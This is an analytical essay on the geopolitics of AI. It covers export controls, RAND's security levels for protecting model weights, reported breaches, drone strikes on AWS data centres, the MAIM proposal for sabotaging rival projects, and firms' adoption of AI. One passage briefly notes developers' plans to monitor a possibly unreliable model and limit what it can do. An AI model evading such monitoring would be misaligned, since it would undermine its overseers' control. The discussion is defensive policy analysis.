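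The choice of controls depends partly on timing. If AI changes the balance of power within two or three years, denying China chips and rented computing now is valuable, even if it encourages Chinese companies to build replacements later. Ding argues that over ten years or more, the controls bring smaller benefits and a greater risk that China develops its own advanced chips and supply chains that the United States cannot reach. Over that period, a ban on selling chips may help Huawei gain customers more than it slows China down. Controls on chipmaking equipment would still limit how many chips Huawei could make until Chinese companies could build the equipment themselves.

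## How much protection model weights justify

Export rules on weights don't stop thieves, so states rely on the companies that hold the weights to secure them. Better security costs those companies money and slows their work. How much security a model justifies depends on who might try to steal it and how much harm the theft would do.

### The five security levels

RAND defines each of its security levels by the most capable attacker that a system at that level could probably stop. For the 2024 report, its researchers interviewed 32 experts, mostly from AI companies, the security industry and national security agencies, and listed the minimum measures for each level. Each list includes everything required at the level below.

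| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Established cloud providers, two-factor login, limits on who can open sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Encrypted weights, kept only on a few monitored servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Few people with access, and only through software that makes copying difficult; two independent layers of defence |
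| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption of the weights during use; four layers |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage with no connection to outside networks, only the most trusted suppliers, safeguards equal to those for top-secret material; eight layers |

The first two levels consist mostly of practices that any careful company would follow. SL4 requires a company to give up much more productivity and convenience. At SL5, engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to repair a critical fault.

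In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible for the time being. A model that serves customers has to be online, and ready-made products could not defend an online system against a determined and capable state. SL5 would first require new equipment, such as a device that holds the weights and accepts only a narrow range of requests. Companies would also have to rethink how they build data centres, and some of this work could take years. RAND expected them to need help from national security agencies. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic* reports that one reason, according to experts who spoke to the Financial Times, is that governments have classified information about what foreign intelligence services can do.

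State help does not guarantee security. Jeffrey Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, notes that China stole many of the designs for the American F-35 fighter, partly through less secure contractors. Brundage gives more hopeful examples. Governments have kept nuclear weapons out of the hands of terrorists, and companies routinely protect the cryptographic keys behind online commerce, although billions of people rely on them. Model weights resemble those keys in one useful way, since hardly anyone who uses a model needs to read the file.

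The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about the lower security levels but not about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Anyone deciding how much to spend on SL5 therefore has only a vague idea of how much protection it would provide.

### Where the laboratories stand

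Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, guessed in February 2024 that most laboratories were between SL2 and SL3. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the report relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not confirm it. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, says the report placed both companies below SL3.

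According to Newsit, Anthropic acknowledges that it must invest more to resist advanced state attackers and regards protecting the strongest models as a matter of national security. OpenAI replied that security is one of its main priorities and that it has many layers of protection, some of which use AI. Neither reply contradicts the reported rating.

The two ratings are nearly three years apart and suggest little progress, but both are rough. RAND never meant its lists as a formal standard, so each rating is a matter of judgement. Because attackers improve, a company also has to keep strengthening its defences to stay at the same level. More importantly, SL3 defences are not designed to stop state agencies. If the report is right, the two companies could expect to repel most criminals but not a serious Chinese or Russian operation.

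### Known thefts and unauthorised access

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. The Meta and Mistral models mentioned earlier were leaked rather than stolen. The lack of confirmed cases is limited evidence of safety, because thefts can stay secret. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If only one theft in five became public, there would be about an even chance that three thefts would all stay secret.

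Two incidents in 2026 come close. In April a small group from a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released to only about 40 technology companies. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating (Daily Sabah, *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*). SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that a member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and that Anthropic saw no sign that the intrusion had gone beyond the contractor's systems. A source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

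The group used the running model, and nobody has reported that it copied the weights. Anthropic could still cut off the group's access, which would have been impossible after a theft. But Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the group had used Mythos continuously since its release and still had access when the story appeared. A foreign intelligence service with the same access could have tested the model's abilities or collected its answers for distillation. Restricting a model to trusted partners therefore gives less secrecy than a developer might assume, and it can fail even if nobody steals the weights.

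The second incident, which did involve weights, was a pair of breaches in October at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs open models for more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, attributes the first breach to a criminal group that wanted money. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026) reports that the group reached partly built models in some cases. The second breach began at an outside cloud provider. Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, and Inc. Russia both report that a company statement of 9 November listed model weights among the compromised data.

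Since Fireworks specialises in open models, most of these weights were probably customers' own adaptations of models that anyone can download. Losing them may be painful for those customers, but it would hardly affect the balance between states. The incident is more useful as a warning that a developer that hosts its weights with another company also depends on that company's suppliers.

### The decision as a calculation

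Let *p*₀ be the chance of theft without an extra security measure and *p*₁ the chance with it. Let *L* be the loss a theft would cause and *K* the cost of the measure. The measure is worth buying if

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *K*

The cost *K* includes delay as well as guards and equipment, and Brundage thinks the delay matters more than the direct expense. If fewer employees can work with the weights, fewer can contribute, and if the company divides its research into sealed compartments, fewer people will notice mistakes. Requiring security clearances for everyone is impractical because American laboratories depend on many foreign researchers. He rules out a measure that would slow a company by 50 percent while its closest competitor is only months behind, though most measures cause far less delay.

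A theft and a slowdown both shorten a developer's lead, so we can measure both in months. Suppose rivals will match a public model six months after its release. If a thief copies it after three months and needs two more to put it to use, the developer loses one month of its lead. A security programme that cuts the chance of this theft from 30 to 10 percent saves 0.2 months on average, or six days. If the programme also slows research by 5 percent, the developer loses 0.3 months, or nine days, over the half-year. The programme would then do more harm than good even if the equipment were free. If it slowed research by only 1 percent, the developer would lose less than two days, and the programme might be worth buying.

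The result is very different for Banerjee's imagined model, which makes its developer's research five times as fast. In the earlier example, four months of secret use widened the developer's lead by 16 months, and a theft at the start would prevent that gain. The same security programme now preserves an average of 0.2 × 16 = 3.2 months of that lead. With a 5 percent slowdown, the developer loses one of the 20 months' progress it would otherwise make, so the programme is clearly worthwhile. It would remain worthwhile for any slowdown below 16 percent.

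But this assumes that the thief can use the model as well as the developer can. If the thief has far fewer chips and the model only doubles the speed of its research, the thief makes eight months' progress in that time instead of four. The theft then shortens the developer's lead by four months instead of 16, and the programme saves only 0.8 months, less than the developer loses to the slowdown. A large advantage in inference capacity therefore reduces how much protection weights justify, at least in this kind of competition.

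It does not reduce the danger from someone who needs a single harmful answer, since a few dozen chips are enough to produce one. If a closed model has a dangerous ability that no free model has, *L* must also include the expected harm from misuse until free models catch up. That can justify strong protection even for a model with little commercial lead.

How much a security measure reduces the chance of theft also depends on which other measures are in place. RAND warns that extra spending on one kind of defence does not make up for gaps in another. If there are three independent ways to reach the weights, each with a 20 percent chance of success, the overall chance of theft is about 49 percent. Closing one of them lowers that by 13 points, to 36 percent, but closing the last one after the other two lowers it from 20 percent to zero. A company that judges each measure separately may therefore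 reject several that would be worth buying together.

### Who should pay

A company counts only its own losses when it decides how much to spend on protecting its weights. Brundage points out that a theft might never become public, in which case the country's security could suffer while the company lost nothing. If a theft would cost the company $1 billion and the country $10 billion, a measure that cuts the risk by 20 percentage points is worth $200 million to the company and $2 billion to the country. The company will therefore refuse to buy many measures that the country needs.

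Ladish thought commercial incentives would lead companies to reach SL3, and perhaps some to reach SL4, but not SL5. He guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, though he admitted the estimate was not well founded. A company that spent that much while its competitors did not would soon fall behind. *AI Security Priorities* therefore recommends public investment in protections that companies cannot justify commercially. Brundage suggests that governments pay for shared research and for public examples of secure software, so that each company does not solve the same problems alone.

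### More sites mean more copies

Securing weights also conflicts with expanding inference capacity. To run a model for more users, a developer may have to put its weights in more data centres, because one site may not have enough chips or electricity. Some of these sites will be abroad, where there is spare power or where customers want their data to stay in their own country. RAND, however, recommends keeping all copies on a small number of tightly controlled systems, since a thief needs only one poorly protected copy.

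If each site has an independent 2 percent chance of having its copy stolen while the model is ahead of its rivals, the chance of at least one theft across 20 sites is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. Foreign sites may be riskier than domestic ones. RAND assumes in its estimates that a foreign state attacks from outside, and notes that companies are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power against targets on their own soil.

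A state can reduce the risk of theft by keeping the newest model at a few sites and running older models everywhere else. With three sites instead of 20, the chance of theft falls from 33 percent to about 6 percent. But if the sites are equally large and the new model is worth 22 percent more per task than the old one, as in the earlier example of a four-month lead, the restriction also reduces the total value of the work by about 15 percent. It is then worthwhile only if the harm from a theft would exceed half of everything the state gains from AI during the period. That is implausible for an ordinary public model but possible for one that greatly speeds up AI research. Such a model also needs fewer sites, because only the developer's own researchers use it. As rivals catch up, a theft would do less harm, so the developer can run the model at more sites.

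A limit on how much data can leave a site also works better for small deployments. If each token of output takes up four bytes, the 300 analysts in the earlier example would receive about 60 megabytes of answers a day. With the hardware limited to that amount, copying out a model file the size of Kimi K3's, 1.56 terabytes, would take about 71 years. The national service with ten million users would send out about two terabytes of answers a day, so a limit high enough to allow them would also let the whole file out in less than a day. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about such limits, and differences in the size of the service they had in mind may explain part of the disagreement.

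### Protected hardware

Confidential computing is meant to let a developer trust the chips without trusting the people who run the building, so that it could safely use many more sites. The weights stay encrypted except inside a protected part of the hardware, which decrypts them only for use, so the machine's operator cannot read them. Gekker and colleagues ranked it fourth in importance among AI security priorities. The experts in RAND's study overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for large commercial services. In early 2025 Brundage wrote that it still could not handle models of the size companies were selling, and that nobody had tested it enough against serious attackers.

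Companies have since begun to offer protected hardware, but a breach at one of them, NEAR AI, showed an important limit. In November 2026 an intruder exploited a flaw in the company's inference software and could have observed customers' requests, including those in confidential mode, as a server processed them, according to The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026). NEAR AI said the technology protects data from whoever operates the machine but not from flaws in the software running inside the protected area. The company did not report a theft of weights. Still, protected hardware seems most useful against a dishonest host, the main added worry at a foreign site. It does much less against flaws in the inference software, which may be the same at every site.

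### Whether strong security encourages racing

Strong security might have the drawback of making states race harder to develop advanced AI. If the loser can easily steal the winner's model, winning brings only a short lead and losing is not so bad. Making theft very difficult lets the winner keep its lead, so states have more to fear from losing.

Suppose a state values being the only one with a decisive model at 100, having it alongside its rival at 40, and being the only one without it at 0. If the loser of the race to build the model steals it with probability *q*, winning is worth 100 − 60*q* on average and losing is worth 40*q*. The stakes of the race are the difference, 100 × (1 − *q*). Reducing the chance of theft from 50 to 10 percent therefore raises the stakes from 50 to 90.

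The calculation probably exaggerates how much security adds to the incentive to race, because a winner whose weights are stolen still keeps some advantage over a thief with few chips. The effect is also small for most models, because preventing theft hardly lengthens the lead if rivals can match a model within months through their own research or distillation. Security would add most to the incentive when a model greatly speeds up AI research, which is also when a theft would do the most damage.

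Ladish gives a reason to prefer strong security even then. Developers' plans for using very capable models safely require much caution, such as monitoring a model that may be unreliable and limiting what it can do. A thief who gets the weights has no obligation to follow those plans. Ladish expects states willing to steal a model to be under pressure and unusually likely to take risks with it, for instance by immediately training it further.

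Weak security can also encourage haste. If a developer expects its model to be stolen soon, it gains little by pausing for tests, since a rival may run the stolen copy in the meantime. With secure weights, the developer could use a month of its lead for testing. It might still not do so, because a domestic competitor may be only a few weeks behind, and better protection against foreign spies would not change that.

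## Military planning: use, attack and replacement

Spies who copy a model leave the original working, but in a war an enemy can also try to destroy the computers that run it. Military planners therefore have to consider both how useful weights and inference capacity would be in a crisis and how quickly they could replace either.

### Work in large data centres

Much of the military work that suits large language models resembles office work. Intelligence staff read intercepted messages, planners compare possible operations, and logistics staff track fuel and spare parts. Models running in a data centre far from the fighting can do all of this.

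In December 2025 the US Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, a service for its roughly three million staff that started with a version of Google's Gemini. If each used 50,000 tokens a day, like the analysts in the earlier example, together they would use as many tokens as 35,000 AI workers produce running nonstop. At the earlier estimates of three to 20 AI workers per chip, that would take 2,000 to 12,000 chips, or about three times as many if everybody worked the same eight hours. Even the highest figure is 0.3 percent of American capacity, so a chip shortage would not stop either country from giving its whole military an assistant.

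Bulk analysis could use far more. Suppose an intelligence agency wants a model like Kimi K3 to read a billion messages a day, each 1,000 tokens long. At two operations per active weight for each token, that takes about 2 × 10²³ operations a day, or roughly 6,000 H100s at 20 percent utilisation. Both countries could easily spare them. But if the agency used 100 times as much computation on each message, for instance to compare it with earlier ones, it would need nearly 600,000 H100s, about a third of China's stock and 5 percent of America's. The American lead in chips therefore matters for the heaviest analysis, provided the extra computation produces useful results.

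National totals of inference capacity overstate what armed forces can use at short notice. Armed forces usually keep secret material on separate networks, so a commercial data centre can't take over the work until officials have approved the site and the developer has supplied a copy of the weights. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* says American agencies are rapidly embedding AI in defence and other government systems, and calls continuity of compute a national security priority. An interruption is more serious once staff have stopped doing the work by hand.

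### Models carried on vehicles and weapons

A drone cannot rely on a distant data centre if the enemy jams its radio link. It needs a model that fits in its memory and runs on the power it carries. A language model with 8 billion weights takes up 4 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. A small computer that reads 100 gigabytes per second from memory could generate at most about 25 tokens per second with it. Kimi K3's file is nearly 400 times as large as that model. Many weapons need only a model that recognises objects in images, which can be much smaller than the 8-billion-weight model.

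In February 2025 the Chinese state-owned arms maker Norinco presented an autonomous support vehicle, the P60, that reportedly used DeepSeek's AI. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so an arms maker in any country could build a vehicle that uses them. Such vehicles are little evidence of China's total inference capacity, because each one carries its own chips, which the others cannot use.

Larger platforms can run larger models. Kimi K3 barely fits in the memory of 20 H100s, which would use about 28 kilowatts. A warship or a truck-mounted generator can supply that much power. A field headquarters could therefore run a near-frontier model even after losing its outside connections, but only for a few users.

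Weights on a weapon are also much harder to keep secret, since the enemy can recover a crashed drone and study it. Encryption and tamper-resistant chips may delay this. If the enemy does extract the weights, it can test camouflage against the model until it finds a pattern the drone fails to recognise. The weaknesses this reveals make the weights valuable to the enemy even if it has a better model. An army that expects to lose drones therefore has to be able to replace their models often.

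### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

In March 2026, Iran retaliated against American and Israeli attacks by striking Gulf states that host US forces, in the first major wartime test of commercial data centres. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that another had landed near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) quotes the company on the structural damage, the loss of power, and the water damage from putting out fires. The sites had guards, fences and cameras to keep out intruders, but these do not stop drones.

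Iran's Revolutionary Guards cited Amazon's ties to American military operations as the reason for attacking its facilities, according to Kanchwala's *Amazon Says Some Data From Iran-Damaged AWS Facilities In Bahrain & UAE*. Whatever the Guards' real motive, when a company sells computing to both banks and armed forces, an enemy can cite the military work to justify attacking the buildings that serve both.

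AWS divides each region into at least three availability zones, groups of data centres far enough apart that one fire or power cut should not affect them all. The zones are within 100 kilometres of each other so that data can pass between them quickly. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes put two of the three UAE zones out of action at once, which defeated the usual plans for recovery. This separation works well against accidents but does not help much against an enemy who can attack several zones on the same day.

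In Bahrain, a second zone failed in April and took the whole region offline. Most customers had already moved to other regions on AWS's advice. On 15 September AWS said it could not recover anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026).

The permanent loss of data shows that files are not always easy to restore. A state can recover weights within hours only if it has stored a copy where the same attack cannot reach it. The customers who moved in time also needed spare capacity elsewhere, and a small country's only spare capacity may be abroad.

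These facilities provided general cloud services, so the strikes do not show how a large AI cluster would fare. Such a cluster depends at least as much on power and cooling, and it puts far more expensive equipment in one place.

### How much a strike would achieve

An attacker is unlikely to destroy every copy of a well-protected set of weights. With an 80 percent chance of destroying each of ten separate copies, it has about an 11 percent chance of destroying them all, and a copy on a drive in a safe may not be on its target list. Destroying enough capacity to change the balance between large states is also difficult. SpaceX's Colossus 2, the biggest AI data centre, has roughly a tenth of American capacity on the earlier estimates. Without it, the United States would still have more than six times China's capacity.

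A strike could do much more harm to one company's research, because a large training run, unlike everyday use of a finished model, needs one connected cluster. Developers save the partly trained weights at intervals, so if they kept those files elsewhere, they would lose only the work since the last save. But they could not continue the run until they had another cluster large enough.

The attacker can put the site out of service without hitting the chips, by cutting the power, disabling the cooling or severing the cables that connect the site to its users. The owner can repair this damage faster than it can rebuild a hall full of servers, so such an attack may be most useful to a state that needs to interrupt its enemy for only a few days.

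### Threats to sabotage a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states use the vulnerability of data centres to prevent a race for superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear strategy of mutual assured destruction.

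The reasoning starts from the assumption that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate the others. Its rivals would fear both this and the state losing control of the system, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could begin covertly, for instance by having an insider corrupt a training run, then move to open cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply, and finally to missiles. If every state expects this response, none has much reason to try to dominate.

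Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the situation of the leading AI powers, because a large project is fairly easy to disrupt. They expect that burying data centres to avoid disruption would be expensive and slow. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes this regime as a possible default and lists precedents such as American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's.

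MAIM is a threat against computing capacity, intended to prevent a rival from producing certain weights. An attack can do this only before the rival has trained the model and stored copies. After that, attacking its data centres can limit how much the rival uses the model but cannot take the model away.

To act in time, a state has to know when a project is getting close. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that the red lines are unclear and hard to monitor, and doubts that sabotage could stop progress. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, adds that attacks may be difficult to attribute and that a state cannot be sure of its ability to retaliate, unlike a nuclear power with submarines at sea. Incomplete knowledge of a rival's clusters is also a serious handicap. If five clusters could each finish the training, and the attacker has an 80 percent chance of locating each one,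 the attacker will find all five only about a third of the time.

Supporters answer that the spying and preparation will happen anyway. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* points out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already watch rival states' technology and prepare to disrupt it as part of their job. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and the article responds by describing them as self-defence. This reasonably answers the moral complaint, but it does not show how a state would know what to attack and when.

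Better defences could make the arrangement more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattack, states could threaten them only with missiles. A government might hesitate to start a war over a suspected training run, and its rival might count on that hesitation. Iran's strikes on AWS are poor evidence of what a government would do in this situation, since Iran was already at war and attacked general cloud facilities, not a rival's AI project.

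MAIM also requires data centres that an enemy can find and hit. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* notes that the proposal includes building them in rural areas, where a strike would not kill civilians. But a government that fears a strike has good reason to disperse or hide its data centres. Strong secrecy around weights makes it even harder for a rival to judge a project's progress.

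Two RAND essays argue for making attacks less rewarding. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop defences against an adversary's AI-enabled forces, so that it could withstand a rival's advance without launching a preventive attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Both strategies depend on no state suddenly gaining an overwhelming lead. If the first superintelligence did bring immediate dominance, spare data centres would do little to protect the states without it.

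### How long replacement takes

Copying a file the size of Kimi K3's weights over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 21 minutes, while restoring a damaged data centre can take many months. When AWS confirmed in early March that drone strikes had damaged its data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, it expected a prolonged recovery (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). At the end of April it said the work would take several months (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*, 2026). In September it was still replacing equipment in the UAE and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027 (Reuters, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*). Continued fighting and commercial caution may explain part of the delay.

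| What the state has lost | Likely time to replace it |
|---|---|
| A copy of the weights, with a backup elsewhere | Minutes to hours |
| A damaged cloud region in a war zone | More than six months, on the AWS evidence |
| A large quantity of chips | Months to years, on the waits that Sastry and colleagues reported in 2024 |
| Large power transformers | Often two years or more in the mid-2020s |
| Taiwan's chip factories | Years |

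While the supply of chips is growing quickly, a large country can make up its losses sooner than the table suggests. If American capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, the world rate that Stanford estimated, new chips make up for the loss of a tenth of the stock in about a month and half of it in about seven months. The country still ends up with less capacity than it would have had, and it needs buildings and power for the new chips, but it does not have to wait for the old site to reopen.

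All this depends on Taiwan, which makes and packages most AI chips. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that moving this work to the United States will take years. Building a factory in America does not end the dependence if its wafers must still go to Taiwan for packaging.

If a war over Taiwan stopped production there, each country would have to rely on the chips it already had and any it could make elsewhere. The United States would start with about 12 million H100-equivalents and China with 1.7 million. Suppose China could keep producing at the rate Epoch AI expects of Huawei in 2026, 880,000 a year, while the United States got no new chips. After two years the United States would have about three and a half times as many as China, down from seven times. This scenario probably overstates China's production, since Huawei is running out of foreign memory and its suppliers'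 factories could also be attacked. The United States would probably get some chips from factories outside Taiwan. Still, an interruption would hurt the United States more, because it depends on Taiwanese production and China has already lost most of its access to it.

The weights would be unaffected, and developers could keep improving them on existing chips. But any chip lost to an attack or breakdown would be very hard to replace. Protecting data centres would therefore become much more valuable at the same time as an enemy had the most reason to strike them.

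### What governments have adopted

A state that mainly values weights would keep several secret copies and run the newest model in a few very secure places. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites for national security and emergency work, with strict partitions and devices that let data travel in only one direction. RAND says governments can build these sites with proven technology, and is more optimistic than it was in 2024 about the highest security level. The sites would protect the weights' confidentiality but would need separate defences against missiles.

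A state that mainly values capacity would spread it over many sites with spare power. The United Arab Emirates seems to have gone furthest. It had planned a five-gigawatt AI campus covering 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening its first part, Stargate UAE. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the project will probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials are considering underground sites, with the most sensitive data inside mountains, and plan to add interceptors, jamming equipment and backup power. The first gigawatt will stay where it is with some extra protection. Reuters' account of the new plan relies on unnamed sources. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said only that work was going as planned and that the details were under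 continuous review.

Dispersal means more sites to defend, and each needs air defences as well as protection against theft. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) recommends deciding which workloads can go in which countries, and on what conditions, before the investments become too costly to reverse.

Priority access to commercial data centres would probably give a large state more capacity in a crisis than any purely military building programme. If the United States gave its armed forces a fifth of its chips, they would have 2.4 million H100-equivalents, more than China's entire stock. The Defense Production Act of 1950, which let presidents put defence orders ahead of civilian ones, is a precedent for such powers. But there is no public sign that the United States has a standing plan to do this with AI data centres, and the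 legal power would be slow to use without approved sites and rehearsed procedures. In August 2026, ARI (2026), an American policy group, was still urging the president to take the much smaller step of designating AI a critical infrastructure sector.

No government has announced a strategic reserve of AI chips either. Keeping chips idle is expensive, because 100,000 H100s could otherwise earn about $1.6 billion a year in rent, and newer chips soon overtake them. A state can get much the same protection by keeping its chips in use and arranging in advance to take them over. Electrical transformers and cooling equipment are better to store, since they take a long time to replace and will still be useful when the next generation of chips arrives.

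## Economic planning and the choices of states without frontier laboratories

In peacetime, armed forces would use only a small part of American inference capacity, so its value to the country depends mostly on what businesses do with the rest. A country can gain from AI by owning a model that foreigners pay to use, by owning the machines that run it, or by doing its own work better. The formula *v* × *C* / *c* assumes that organisations have enough tasks to use all the capacity. If they are ready to give AI only *T* tasks a day, the daily value is *v* multiplied by *T* or by *C* / *c*, whichever is smaller. When *T* is smaller, more chips add no value, and better weights help only by making each task more valuable or by leading organisations to give AI more tasks.

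### Adoption as a third position

Jeffrey Ding thinks *T* matters most. In his view, a technology changes the balance of power once it has spread through a country's economy, and the country with the best version may not be the one that spreads it furthest. According to ChinAI, his research covers the slow spread of more than ten general-purpose technologies. Electricity affected armies mainly through communications, transport and logistics, and hardly at all through dramatic new weapons.

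AI might spread faster because it can do some of the work of installing itself. Ding responds with an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and their main job became designing the AI agents' working environment and monitoring the results. Ding expects similar changes to take much longer across a whole economy or army. The experiment also supports the view that AI can speed its own adoption, since three people did build the product this way.

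### How much firms use AI

The United States is a good test of Ding's view because it has the leading closed models and most of the world's AI chips. If either were enough, American firms should be using AI heavily by now.

The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in surveys from December 2025 to May 2026, 17 to 20 percent of American firms had used AI in the previous two weeks. In early May the share was about 40 percent in the information sector, 34 percent in finance and 14 percent in retail. Use grew among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones.

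Comparisons over longer periods need care because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. Until then it asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, and the share of firms reporting such use rose from 4.6 percent in early 2024 to 10 percent in September 2025, according to EIG, an American economic research group. The bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function and got 17.3 percent, so most of the apparent jump that autumn came from the new wording.

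Counting firms also understates use, because large firms are more likely to have adopted AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* uses the same survey and finds that firms employing 32 percent of workers had adopted it by January 2026. But 57 percent of the adopters used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions that the Census Bureau lists. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses that had been through the bank's training programme, in which 86 percent used AI but only 15 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations. Owners who sign up for such a programme are probably keener than most, so the 86 percent figure is a poor guide to small firms in general, and the gap between use and full integration is more informative.

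This use had done little for firms' productivity by the start of 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, reports a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries. Nearly nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity from 2023 to 2025, and the average effect on sales per employee was 0.29 percent. On average, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, but 60 percent expected no effect. These figures are executives' impressions, collected before Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 or Kimi K3 came out.

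In the same survey, 78 percent of American firms used some form of AI, compared with 71 percent of British, 65 percent of German and 59 percent of Australian firms. These shares are far higher than the Census Bureau's, partly because they include older kinds of machine learning. Britain, Germany and Australia own no frontier laboratory, but their firms were not far behind. For adoption, access to good models seems to be nearly as useful as owning them, for as long as the access lasts.

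### More code, but few more products

Programmers have adopted AI faster than most workers, so what happens in software may later happen elsewhere. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines records of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with data on their use of AI tools. The researchers matched developers with similar ones and tracked their output as they adopted each generation of tools. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of code changes by 40 percent. Adding interactive agents brought the total gain to 140 percent, and autonomous agents brought it to 180 percent.

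The gains were larger in projects started than in software released or used. Developers who used AI started about 50 percent more projects but published only 30 percent more releases, according to MIT Sloan. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in the number of new apps and no increase in total usage.

They blame the steps that people still do, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. To see what 0.25 implies, let *A* be the amount of AI work and *H* the amount of human effort, both starting at 1 and equally important. Output is then

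(½ × *A*⁻³ + ½ × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *A* rises by 180 percent and *H* stays the same, output rises by 24 percent. If *A* rises sevenfold, roughly the American lead over China in chips, output rises by 26 percent, and further increases in *A* add nothing. At that point, 10 percent more human effort would raise output by nearly 10 percent. The equal weights are only an assumption, and firms may find ways to need less human effort. But on these numbers, a country that already has plenty of AI workers gains very little from adding more if the way people work with them does not change.

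An earlier study in *Science*, *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), found a similar gap between use and output. AI wrote an estimated 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States, which raised quarterly code contributions by 3.6 percent. Only experienced developers benefited significantly. The American lead in using AI to code was shrinking, which supports Ding's claim that owning the best models does not guarantee a lead in using them.

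### Whether a shortage of capacity holds adoption back

Someone who ranks capacity first can reply that firms would use more AI if there were enough chips to run it. Moonshot rationed access in July by stopping new subscriptions, and Nvidia says it has more orders than it can fill. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) quote Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that his biggest problem was a lack of power rather than a glut of computing. A Wall Street analyst told them that anyone with the power to run a GPU would find customers, "whatever the power costs".

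This is good evidence of a shortage among companies that sell AI and their heaviest customers. It does not explain why four out of five American firms use no AI, since a shop or a small office needs very little capacity. In the Census survey, 20 to 23 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, only about three points more than were already using it. If many firms had been waiting for capacity, the difference should have been larger. Firms' expectations have been a fair guide in the past, since adoption in the first half of 2025 matched them, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* took the autumn 2025 surveys as a sign of weak demand. Use has grown a little since then, but weak demand is still a better explanation for most small firms than a chip shortage.

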